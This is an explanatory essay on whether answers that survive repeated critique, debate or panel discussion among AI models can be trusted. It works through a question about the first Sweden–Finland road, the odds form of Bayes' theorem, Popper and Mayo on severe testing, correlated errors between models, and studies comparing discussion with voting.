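# Whether repeated critique by AI models can establish that an answer is true

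## How models generate and attack candidate answers

A large language model, a program trained on text to reply to what people type, will produce an answer to almost any question, including ones no person has answered. Checking those answers takes time and expertise. When both are scarce, developers often use models for the checking too. One model proposes an answer, others look for mistakes in it, and people see the answer that passes these checks. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much credibility an answer gains this way.

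A candidate answer is a proposed answer that the people running a critique procedure do not yet know to be true or false. A critique is a model's written attempt to find an error in that answer, and the critic is the model that writes it. A round is one pass of critique, with or without a revision or a reply. Some procedures add a judge, which is a model or person that reads the exchange and gives the verdict. A candidate answer survives if the procedure still accepts it after a given number of rounds.

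### One question, three procedures

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In one of them, a user of the history site asked when and where the first overland road ran from Sweden into Finland. The user wanted a road that was deliberately built or developed and that served the region, so hunting tracks do not count. The Gulf of Bothnia lies between the two countries, so an overland route has to go round its northern end, near the town of Tornio.

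UQ's page for *What was the first overland road from Sweden to Finland?* (2020) lists nine answers by models. In most of them the road runs through Tornio, but the dates differ. The answer by OpenAI's o3 dates the road to the early 1640s. According to that answer, the Swedish crown extended a post road north in stages after a postal ordinance of 1636, and in 1642 the road reached Tornio, where it met an older Finnish road. GPT-5's answer dates it to the 1630s, on the grounds that the Finnish coastal road became an official post road in 1638. According to o4-mini's answer, no true overland link existed for most of the period of Swedish rule.

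The simplest way to work on such an answer is a loop. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which a single model does every step. The model writes a first answer. It then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to write feedback that points to a particular passage and proposes a particular change. Next it receives the question again, along with all earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new version. The loop stops after a fixed number of passes (at most four in the paper's experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that nothing more needs changing. The output is the last version.

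Nie and colleagues ran only the critique step of such a loop on an answer by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed the road at Tornio and dated its origins to the 17th and 18th centuries. The first critique described the outline as plausible but faulted the answer for giving no firm date and no sources. It also added claims of its own, including that Tornio had official coaching inns by 1622. The second and third critiques repeated these objections without adding to them. If the procedure had let Gemini revise its answer, the obvious fix would have been to add the critic's 1622 date, which would have met the objection about the missing date. The answer might well have survived further critique without anyone checking that date in an archive.

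In a panel, several models write and revise answers in a loop. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) gave copies of one model the same problem, showed each copy what the others had written, and asked each for an updated answer. They mostly used three copies and two rounds. If the copies still disagreed at the end, they took the majority answer.

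*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who is human in the original proposal, then picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's worked example, the debate ends when one debater resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It does not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the next statement might reveal a flaw the judge has missed.

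On the road question, one debater could defend o3's date and the other GPT-5's. The first would argue that a decree does not show that the road existed, and that the last stage to Tornio opened only in 1642. The second would reply that by 1638 the crown already maintained a continuous route on both sides of the river. The debate would end in a verdict for one of them, though both could be wrong. Finland's postal museum, Postimuseo, writes in *Ostrobothnian Coastal Road* that the Finnish part of the route took shape slowly during the 17th and 18th centuries. This does not refute either date, since a road that workers were still improving in 1750 may have been passable in 1640. But both answers depend on the Finnish part being in place by about 1640, so neither debater would gain by mentioning it.

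*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes an arrangement that avoids that particular difficulty. One model proposes a solution, and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree with it. After a set number of rebuttals, the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic has no date of its own to defend, so it could bring up the museum's account.

A debate follows only one of the lines of argument that the two sides could pursue. An argument tree keeps the others too. The question is the root, the candidate answers branch from it, objections branch from each answer, and replies branch from each objection. A judge reads every complete path and scores its endpoint, and the procedure then passes the scores back towards the root. Suppose a judge gives o3's answer 0.9 after an exchange about whether a route that includes the ferry over the Torne River is overland, and 0.4 after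 an exchange about the museum's account. If the procedure scores an answer by its strongest attack, the answer gets 0.4. The procedure outputs a score for each answer and can select the best.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, built trees of this kind in 2026 with 50 solutions to a problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500, excluding judging. The number of calls multiplies with every added level, so the experimenters fix the depth and sample sizes beforehand to stay within budget.

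The output can also be a record of objections. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) looks for limitations that a scientific paper's authors left unstated. Five critics work separately, and each must support a claimed limitation with a quotation from the paper. A model representing the paper's authors then rebuts the claim, and the critic must revise or withdraw it. The designers limited the tree to a depth of one because they found that deeper trees slightly improved coverage but let in many more bad objections.

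None of these stopping rules depends on when the road opened. A procedure with a larger budget runs longer and produces more critique, but the date in its answer may still be as wrong as it was in the first round.

### Four things that survival might establish

UQ's validator, a chain of model checks, passed the o3 answer, but UQ later recorded that the answer failed human verification. The pass established only that no critic found an error. Nie and colleagues built the validator to rule out wrong answers and do not present a pass as proof that an answer is right. The critics' verdicts were also uneven. The answers by three OpenAI models, o3, GPT-5 and o3 Pro, all name the coastal post road, so the route does not explain why the validator passed the first two and failed the third.

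People often take survival to mean more than that. They may conclude that the answer is defensible, meaning that someone who holds it can meet the known objections. That is useful to know, but defensible answers can contradict each other. For example, both 1638 and 1642 can be defended, and the choice between them depends partly on whether one dates a road from its official status or from the completion of its last stage.

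Calling the surviving answer probably true implies that more than half of the answers that survive this procedure, on questions like this one, are correct. To support that claim, someone must have counted the correct answers or have a good argument for what the count would be, however eloquent the critiques are.

Proof requires an outside check, a test whose result does not depend on the models' opinion. Examples include an experiment and a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. History has no proof checker, and the closest equivalent is a document. The o3 answer cites a road ordinance of 25 May 1642 that lists Tornio as the terminus of the new road, and an archivist could look for it. Critics that cannot search for sources could discuss the citation indefinitely without establishing whether the ordinance exists. Nie and colleagues report that invented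 references were common in the wrong answers that their validator passed.

Confusing these claims does limited harm where an answer key exists, because an examiner who wrongly assumes that surviving answers are true can mark them and soon find out. The road question has no answer key, so the mistake can persist through any number of rounds, and each round without a new objection looks like support for it. Nie and colleagues dealt with this by testing their validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. They found similar patterns on 30 Stack Exchange questions that people had already answered. That is reasonable evidence, though from a small set, and questions that people managed to answer may differ from those they did not.

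### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Once there is an answer key, the counting is simple. In a hypothetical example, a procedure accepts or rejects each of 100 candidate answers, 10 of which are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of candidate answers that are correct before any critique, here 10%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the procedure accepts, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 8 out of 26, or about 31%. A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the procedure accepts, and here there are 18.

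These critics pass 80% of the correct answers and only 20% of the wrong ones, so a correct answer is four times as likely to survive (the likelihood ratio). Yet more than two thirds of the answers they accept are wrong, because 90 of the 100 answers were wrong to begin with. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because the critics give the right verdict on 80 answers out of 100, while a procedure that rejected everything would be right on 90 without finding any correct answers. Real validators can perform similarly. The most precise one that Nie and colleagues report on their exam questions reached a precision of 40% and accepted only about a quarter of the correct answers.

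A procedure is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it gave each of the 26 accepted answers 90% confidence, about 23 should be correct, but only 8 are. If another round removed none of the 26 but raised the stated confidence to 95%, precision would stay at 31% and calibration would get worse.

### Early hopes and early results, 2018 to 2024

These methods rest on the hope that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Irving and colleagues took the idea from computational complexity, where the solutions to many problems are easy to check even if they are hard to find. In 2023 self-refinement seemed to support this hope. Madaan and colleagues reported average gains of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks, several of which they scored by human or model preference. On mathematics, however, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%,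 and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. Du and colleagues had better results with panels, which raised accuracy on school mathematics from 77% to 85%.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then showed that some of the earlier successes had relied on the answer key to decide when to stop. Stopping at the first correct answer prevents the model from changing it to a wrong one. Without the key, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89% after two. Panels also scored lower than a plain majority vote, 83% against 88.2%, when both used nine responses.

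Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to colour graphs so that no two connected points shared a colour, a task where a short program can check any solution. GPT-4 solved 16% of the problems in one attempt but only 2% when it criticised its own work, largely because it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. When they dropped the critique and repeated the question up to 15 times until the program accepted a solution, GPT-4 solved 40%. Self-critique helped on one of their four tasks, a block-stacking puzzle, raising the success rate from 40% to 55%. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work up to May 2024, found no reliable case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Correction worked with reliable outside feedback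 or after large-scale training for the purpose.

These experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and their contemporaries, so their failure rates can't be assumed to apply to the models of 2026. Their lessons about method remain more useful, especially the need to ask what stops the loop and what the same number of calls would have achieved without critique. By 2025 there was some new evidence for the original hope. Nie and colleagues found that as models improved, their ability to validate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly and judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. But most of the answers it judged were wrong, and rejecting every answer would have been more accurate.

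## What surviving an attack is worth as evidence

In the hypothetical table above, the odds that an answer was correct were 1 to 9 before any critique and 8 to 18, or 4 to 9, among the survivors. Survival multiplied the odds by four, which is the likelihood ratio. The same arithmetic holds for any procedure that accepts some answers and rejects others:

odds after survival = prior odds × P(survive if true) ÷ P(survive if false)

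This rule is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. Each P is a probability, and the prior odds come from the base rate. The number of critics and the length of their critiques matter only if they change the two probabilities. If a wrong answer would survive as often as a correct one, the ratio is 1 and survival doesn't change the odds.

### Popper and Mayo on tests that a false claim would pass

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who had never seen the child, easily explained the case with his theory and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience had presumably now grown by one case. The theory could have explained any case, so explaining one more was no evidence for it. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by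 contrast, implied that stars near the sun would look slightly displaced during an eclipse, and photographs could have shown that they were not.

Popper concluded that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from "a serious but unsuccessful attempt to falsify the theory". He called a theory that passes such tests "corroborated", by which he did not mean probable. He wanted people to ask which tests a theory had withstood instead of trying to give it a probability.

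It is hard to say what makes an attack on an answer serious. A language model told to attack an answer will write something that reads like a serious attack whether or not it could have found the error. In *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2006) raises a related objection to Popper's followers, who held that it is reasonable to believe whichever claim has best survived serious criticism. The first hypothesis anyone proposes has no rivals, so it has "best survived" even if nobody has examined it closely. A procedure that outputs the highest-scoring of several answers has the same weakness.

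Mayo's alternative is severity. A claim passes a severe test if it passes a test that it would very probably have failed had it been false. In Mayo's example, passing an exam on sixth-grade material is little evidence that a student, Isaac, is ready for college, because students who are not ready would pass it too.

Severity corresponds to a low P(survive if false) in the odds rule, but Mayo does not accept the rest of the rule as a measure of evidence. Suppose Isaac comes from a suburb where 95% of students are ready for college. Even after a poor exam result, the probability that he is ready remains high, but Mayo denies that this high probability is good evidence that he is ready. Mayo also calls it a fallacy to assign a single hypothesis the success rate of the group it was drawn from. On that view, the 31% precision in the table applies to the 26 accepted answers only as a group, not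 to any one of them.

The group figure is the useful one for someone deciding whether to send 26 answers to an archivist. Mayo's distinction still matters, because if 95% of the candidate answers are correct to begin with, critics who approve everything will achieve 95% precision without testing anything.

Mayo (2025) warns in *Severe Testing* that evidence can strongly favour one hypothesis over another while hardly testing it. One white swan rules out "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis by an infinite ratio, yet it hardly tests the 90% figure. The debate over whether the Swedish road dates from 1638 or 1642 has the same weakness because it compares only those two dates. "False" in the odds rule therefore has to cover every way of being wrong, including dates that neither debater proposed.

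### The same critics, round after round

Suppose a procedure receives 100 candidate answers, of which 20 are true, and true answers always survive. Of the 80 false answers, 40 contain an error that the author and all the critics miss for the same reason (a shared blind spot), so these always survive too. Each of the other 40 has a 50% chance of surviving each round.

The first round removes about 20 false answers. Someone who tests the critics on one round with an answer key will correctly find that the critics pass 75% of false answers. If that person assumes every later round is a fresh test with the same pass rate, they will expect 24% of the false answers to survive five rounds (0.75⁵) and 0.3% to survive twenty.

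| Rounds | False answers that really survive, of 80 | Real chance that a survivor is true | Chance reported by someone who assumes independent rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | about 41 | 33% | 51% |
| 20 | 40 | 33% | 99% |

The 75% was an average over two groups, and it applies only while both are present in the original proportions. By the sixth round, nearly every false answer left is in the blind spot, meaning that these critics will never reject it. If *b* is the share of the original false answers that are in the blind spot, no number of rounds can push the likelihood ratio above 1/*b*. Here *b* is one half, so the ratio cannot exceed 2, and the odds that the answer is true can rise only from 1:4 to 1:2. If the blind spot covered only 5% of false answers, the limit would be 20 and the chance of truth could reach 83%. A different kind of check that shrinks the blind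 spot would therefore add much more evidence than a twenty-first round of the same critique.

The example optimistically assumes that every true answer survives. GPT-4 rejected most of the correct graph colourings that Stechly and colleagues gave it. If each true answer had even a 5% chance of being rejected in each round, about 7 of the 20 would remain after twenty rounds, along with 40 false ones. A surviving answer would then have a 15% chance of being true, which is lower than before the critique began.

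The person who reports 99% could notice a problem without an answer key, because their assumption implies that about 20 answers will survive twenty rounds, but 60 do. However, it's easy to take many rounds without a rejection as a sign that all the remaining answers are true, because true answers would produce the same result.

### Why critics miss the same errors

The simplest cause is that the author and the critic are the same model. Koren (2026) writes in *Theorist Toolbox* that a model cannot flag an error it does not perceive. Different models may still share training data, so they can all learn the same wrong date from a popular web page. Critics given the same prompt may all check the logic and skip the references. A critic that reads the earlier critiques may also be influenced by them, as may have happened with the second and third critiques of Gemini's answer about the road.

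Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, both as solvers and as checkers. Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a closely related model. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models may find little when they recheck their own answers because they already check their work while writing it.

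Using a different model as the critic helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, whose questions had three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when those had different makers and designs. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong options that would mislead people too, but an error that misleads every critic goes uncaught whatever the reason.

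*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *r*, the judges are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct,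 so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

Newer models show the pattern more strongly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. But adding weak judges to gain independence lowered accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

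*LLMs as a Jury* provides the best case for using several models. Liu (2026) had models from different companies solve each problem without seeing any candidate answers or each other's work, then chose the candidate that matched their most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, the highest rate possible with that pool of candidates. A model that scored its own candidates picked a correct one 30% of the time.

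Liu also measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer, an error that checking for agreement cannot detect. This never happened on two sets of competition problems, but it did on 4% of olympiad problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Answers to the competition problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so mistaken models rarely give the same one. Critics that can only accept or reject an answer lack this protection, because two that miss different flaws both accept the answer.

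*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a worse outcome on legal questions. Fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction, finding that the errors different models caught in psychology papers were surprisingly uncorrelated. A long paper has many places to check, and models that check different ones can usefully pool their findings. However, the experiment does not establish whether some errors escape all the models.

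### Choosing a survivor from a large pool

Even critics without a shared blind spot can give a misleading result if they judge enough candidates. Suppose each false answer has a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others. If the pool contains 50 false answers and no true one, at least one false answer will survive 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The procedure's operators could then present a false answer and still accurately say that their critics reject 95% of false answers.

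If we add one true answer that always survives, the prior odds that any one candidate is true are 1 to 50. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds that a survivor is true are 2 to 5, a chance of about 29%. On average, two or three false answers survive along with the true one.

Mayo calls the same problem in statistics "biasing selection effects". Researchers who try many hypotheses and report the best fit are likely to find a good one even when none of the hypotheses is true. Mayo proposes judging the whole search by its error rate, which in the example is 92% when the pool contains no true answer. The 5% figure applies to a single candidate chosen before the critique.

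Generating more candidates makes it more likely that a checker will accept one, without necessarily making the accepted answer more reliable. Lu and colleagues show that if a model keeps producing answers until a checker accepts one, the share of accepted answers that are correct settles at the checker's precision. When a model revises its answer after each objection, each revision is another attempt, and the objections can steer it towards errors the critics miss.

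### What critique can add without new data

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, limits what discussion alone can add. When a process transforms data without taking in new observations, its output cannot carry more information about the world than the data did. In a critique loop, the data are whatever the models learned in training, together with the prompt and any documents in it. The transcript after twenty rounds therefore cannot contain more information about when the road opened than those sources did. Random variation between attempts changes the wording but adds no information about Sweden.

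The limit applies to all the information the models have, not just what is in the first answer. A model might have read the postal museum's account in training but left it out of the first answer, and a critic could bring it up. If the critic is a different model, the limit applies to the two models' combined information. Once a critic searches an archive or someone runs an experiment, there are new data and the old limit no longer applies.

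The inequality matters little for questions of reasoning. Whether 8,051 is prime follows from the rules of arithmetic, so answering requires calculation but no further information about the world. If a model wrongly classifies it as prime, a critic can prove the error by finding that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

Koren's experiment in economic theory includes a more realistic case. One team of model agents proposed a scheme to reward teachers for honest grading. Its reviewer rejected the scheme because the reward, as defined, did not depend on what the teacher had observed and so could not encourage honesty. In a separate run, a second model attacked the first one's claims, with simulations and a human to sort the objections, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. This is a single example whose mathematics Koren has not verified, but it shows a reviewer working out consequences that the proposers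 had overlooked.

Broader tests show the same pattern. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer, given astrophysics papers with planted errors, found about half of the numerical and mathematical errors but only 9% of the citation errors. Unlike a wrong number, which often conflicts with something else in the paper, a false citation can be consistent with the rest of it.

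### Measuring the ratio with planted errors and known answers

To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers can run the complete procedure, with all its rounds, on answers already known to be correct or wrong, then divide the survival rate of the correct answers by that of the wrong ones. Measuring one round and multiplying the result across rounds would repeat the mistake in the worked example. The number of answers tested also limits how large a ratio the test can support. If none of 100 wrong answers survives, their true survival rate could still be about 3%, so the test wouldn't support a ratio much above 33.

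One way to get wrong answers for a test is to insert errors deliberately. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 scientific papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best AI reviewer mentioned the error in 27% of the papers. In some failures, the reviewer had noted the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. In the astrophysics test, a system called Skepthical found about 71% of the planted errors.

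These rates supply only one of the two numbers in the likelihood ratio. The psychology test used 100 errors planted in ten papers, after a first set proved too easy, but did not count false alarms. A critic that objected to every paper would find every planted error and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Even with no false alarms, and assuming a paper survives whenever the reviewer misses its error, finding 27% of errors gives a ratio of about 1.4. Survival would then raise the probability that a paper is sound from 20% to 26%. Finding 71% of errors would raise it to about 46%.

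A critic can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores separately whether a model correctly calls a solution flawed and whether it identifies the flaw that experts found. A critic that does well only on the first score may be reacting to some surface feature, and could fail on other questions.

All of this assumes that the measured ratio also holds for open questions. Planted errors are a doubtful guide because somebody had to think of them, and neither the author nor the critics would think of an error in a blind spot they share. Models' own wrong answers to questions with known answers, as in Nie and colleagues' exam test, are closer to the real case. The answer key must not come from another model, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the key overstates the accuracy of weaker models, partly by marking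 mistakes it shares with them as correct.

Difficulty can change the ratio too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors by automatic checkers, cites a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Even if it had passed every correct answer, its likelihood ratio would have fallen from about 3.1 to 1.2. The same checker rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. Open questions tend to be hard, and people usually give them to the strongest models available, so a ratio measured on easier questions is likely to be too high for them.

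## Models that revise over several rounds: accuracy and confidence

The calculations above mostly treat a candidate answer as fixed, so critics can only accept or reject it. When models revise, the answer can change in every round, and a correct answer can become wrong. Revision raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it makes wrong. Without an answer key, observers see mainly that the models on a panel increasingly agree, which can happen whether or not accuracy improves.

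### Discussion compared with a vote

In a panel like the one Du and colleagues used, copies of one model read each other's answers and reasoning, revise their own answers and then vote. Any gain could therefore come from the discussion or from the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two effects by also taking a vote before any discussion.

The experiments used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B, both small open-weight models. The seven sets of questions included arithmetic, medicine, and predicting which of two replies people had preferred.

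| Average accuracy | One copy alone | Vote, no discussion | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 3 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The vote without discussion did best for both models, and longer discussions did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, the vote's whole advantage came from the two sets of mathematical questions. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion. On the other five sets, two rounds of discussion averaged 70.3%, compared with 69.1% for the vote, but this lead was gone after five rounds.

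Stronger models lost less accuracy through discussion but gained little. After discussion, three copies of GPT-4 scored within 1.6 percentage points of the vote on all four question sets that Choi and colleagues tried, more often below it than above. With a larger Qwen model, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and discussion scored 94.0% at best. Giving the copies different roles had mixed results. A panel that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for the vote, but a similar panel scored far below the vote in mathematics.

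Du and colleagues found that discussion beat voting. Part of the disagreement may come from how a program extracts the final answer from a model's reply. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier extraction method on school mathematics, discussion scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the models to state the final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The earlier method marked some correct answers as wrong, so some of the apparent benefit of discussion may have come from tidier formatting.

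### Why the average belief stays flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of belief. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer (the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution), and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total weight. A copy's "belief in the correct answer" is its probability of giving that answer. When a copy reads the panel's answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each member that gave it.

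Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each answer given then adds 1 to the weight on that answer. If all five copies answer correctly, their belief in the correct answer rises to 11/15, or 73%. If none does, it falls to 6/15, or 40%. On average three of the five are right, which gives 9/15, or 60% again. A single discussion can therefore move the panel towards either answer, but over many discussions these movements average out to zero.

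More generally, let *p* be a copy's belief in the correct answer, *S* its total weight, and *q* the average belief of the *n* members whose answers it reads, including itself. Then:

expected belief after the round = (*pS* + *qn*) ÷ (*S* + *n*)

This equals *p* exactly when *q* = *p*, meaning that the average belief of the copy's neighbours equals its own. Choi and colleagues prove that if this condition holds in every round, belief in the correct answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is its present value. Identical copies that all read each other meet the condition, as does a copy that reads only its own earlier answers. A weak model among strong ones does not, because its neighbours raise its belief and it lowers theirs.

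Voting, by contrast, amplifies a small advantage. If five independent copies each have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3% of the time, rising to about 85% with 25 copies. Discussion before the vote does not improve accuracy further. In the example, a vote after one exchange would be right 67.5% of the time, slightly less than without the exchange, because the copies now share whatever chance majority they saw. Voting also amplifies errors. If each copy has only a 40% chance of being right and the copies that are wrong all choose the same answer, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

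The theorem assumes that the copies update by counting answers and ignoring the reasons for them, so an argument that exposes an arithmetic slip counts as much as one that repeats it. The result therefore describes what happens when critique adds no information about the truth beyond the answers themselves. Experiments are needed to determine whether real critique adds such information.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of the individual copies through five rounds and describe the curves as essentially flat. For Qwen, accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value on four of the seven tasks. Discussion apparently lowered it on the other three, from 54% to 49% in arithmetic, from 77% to 73% in school mathematics and from 49% to 40% in formal logic. In arithmetic, one copy answering alone scored 81%. The curve seems to begin after the first exchange, so that exchange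 may have caused most of the drop.

They also tested a rule that stopped a copy from changing its answer once it had given the correct one. With this rule, the vote after five rounds averaged 83% accuracy, well above the 77% for a vote without discussion. Applying the rule requires the answer key, as did the early self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. Two other rules, which used the majority's answer instead of the key, recovered most of the accuracy lost through discussion but still averaged slightly below the vote without discussion.

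### When discussion adds something

*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the belief model. After reading the other answers, each copy also adds weight according to its own assessment of the arguments. Critique helps when it favours the correct answer more strongly than the panel already does. Suppose that each copy in the example has 5 units of this extra weight to distribute. If 3 go to the correct answer, belief stays at 60%, because the assessment only repeats what the copy already believed. If 4 do, the expected belief rises to 13/20, or 65%, and if only 2 do, it falls to 55%.

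Even good critique has diminishing returns in this model. If 4 of 5 units went to the correct answer in every round, the first round would add 5 percentage points, the second 2.5 and the third about 1.6. The copies also read more of the same text each round, so their errors become more correlated and the final vote combines fewer independent answers, which can make accuracy peak early and then decline.

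To make critique more informative, Liu and colleagues trained models to assess conflicting solutions. In each training step, the model solved a mathematics problem several times, then received two of its own solutions and produced a final answer. In the most successful version, the two solutions gave the model's two most common answers. A program rewarded the model if its final answer matched the known one. The comparison models were trained similarly, but without the stage in which the model received two of its solutions and answered again.

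The test used five copies, one round of discussion and four sets of mathematics problems. For the comparison version of Qwen3-8B, discussion lowered average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the new training, discussion raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the training increased the gain from discussion from almost nothing to 3.5 points, although discussion still lowered its accuracy by about a point on the largest and easiest set. When the panels continued for more rounds, accuracy on three of the four sets rose at first and then fell, as the model predicts. The training used thousands of mathematics problems with known answers, so it is uncertain how much the improved critique would help with a question like the date of the Swedish road.

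Discussion can also help without special training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from the questions on which the vote is wrong but at least one member has the correct answer. They call the share of such questions recoverable headroom. Discussion gains by rescuing these answers, or occasionally by finding a correct answer that nobody proposed at first, and it loses by spoiling answers that the vote had right:

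gain over the vote = *H* × (share of *H* rescued) + *N* × (share of *N* newly solved) − *V* × (share of *V* spoiled)

Here *H* is the headroom, *N* is the share of questions for which no model gives the correct answer, and *V* is the share for which the vote is correct.

In one of their panels, the headroom disappeared within five rounds. The panel consisted of four variants of Qwen3-4B, made by adding small random changes to the model's weights. Before discussion, the vote was right on 72% of 300 questions and at least one member was right on 84%, so the headroom was 12 percentage points. Five rounds of discussion raised the vote's accuracy to 76%, but also eliminated correct minority answers on about 8% of the questions, so the share with at least one correct member fell to 76% too. Wherever the vote was still wrong, no member now gave the correct answer, so further discussion had no correct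 minority answer to recover.

Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary panels with a vote over 20 separate answers, using the same computing budget for both. The results slightly favoured discussion. With Qwen3-4B, discussion averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions and the vote 71.6%. Most of the difference came from 60 questions on moral topics, where discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without those questions, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. With another small model, OLMo 3 7B, discussion led by 1.9 points on average, but each method scored higher on four of the eight sets.

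Their better evidence that models respond to reasons comes from an experiment that held the candidate answers fixed. They took saved discussions containing both a correct and a wrong answer, and changed only what one member read from its peers. That member read the reasoning behind either a correct or a wrong answer, matched in length and with every mention of the answer removed. On both sets of questions, both models favoured the correct answer more when they read the correct reasoning. There would have been no such difference if the models had only counted their peers' answers.

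Whether a model gains from discussion may depend on the model. Qwen3-4B improved, but the older and smaller Qwen2.5-3B gained little from the same procedure. Choi and colleagues' flat curves also come from older-generation models.

Another remedy is to start with more varied answers. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated ten answers and began the discussion with five chosen to include as many distinct answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance of having at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91%. Discussion was then more accurate than the vote on most question sets, but about two points less accurate for both models on a broad test of 57 subjects, possibly because choosing distinct answers discards information about how often each one occurred. Across more than 26,000 questions, the variety of the first answers was barely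 correlated with the gain from discussion (0.07 for one model and 0.02 for the other).

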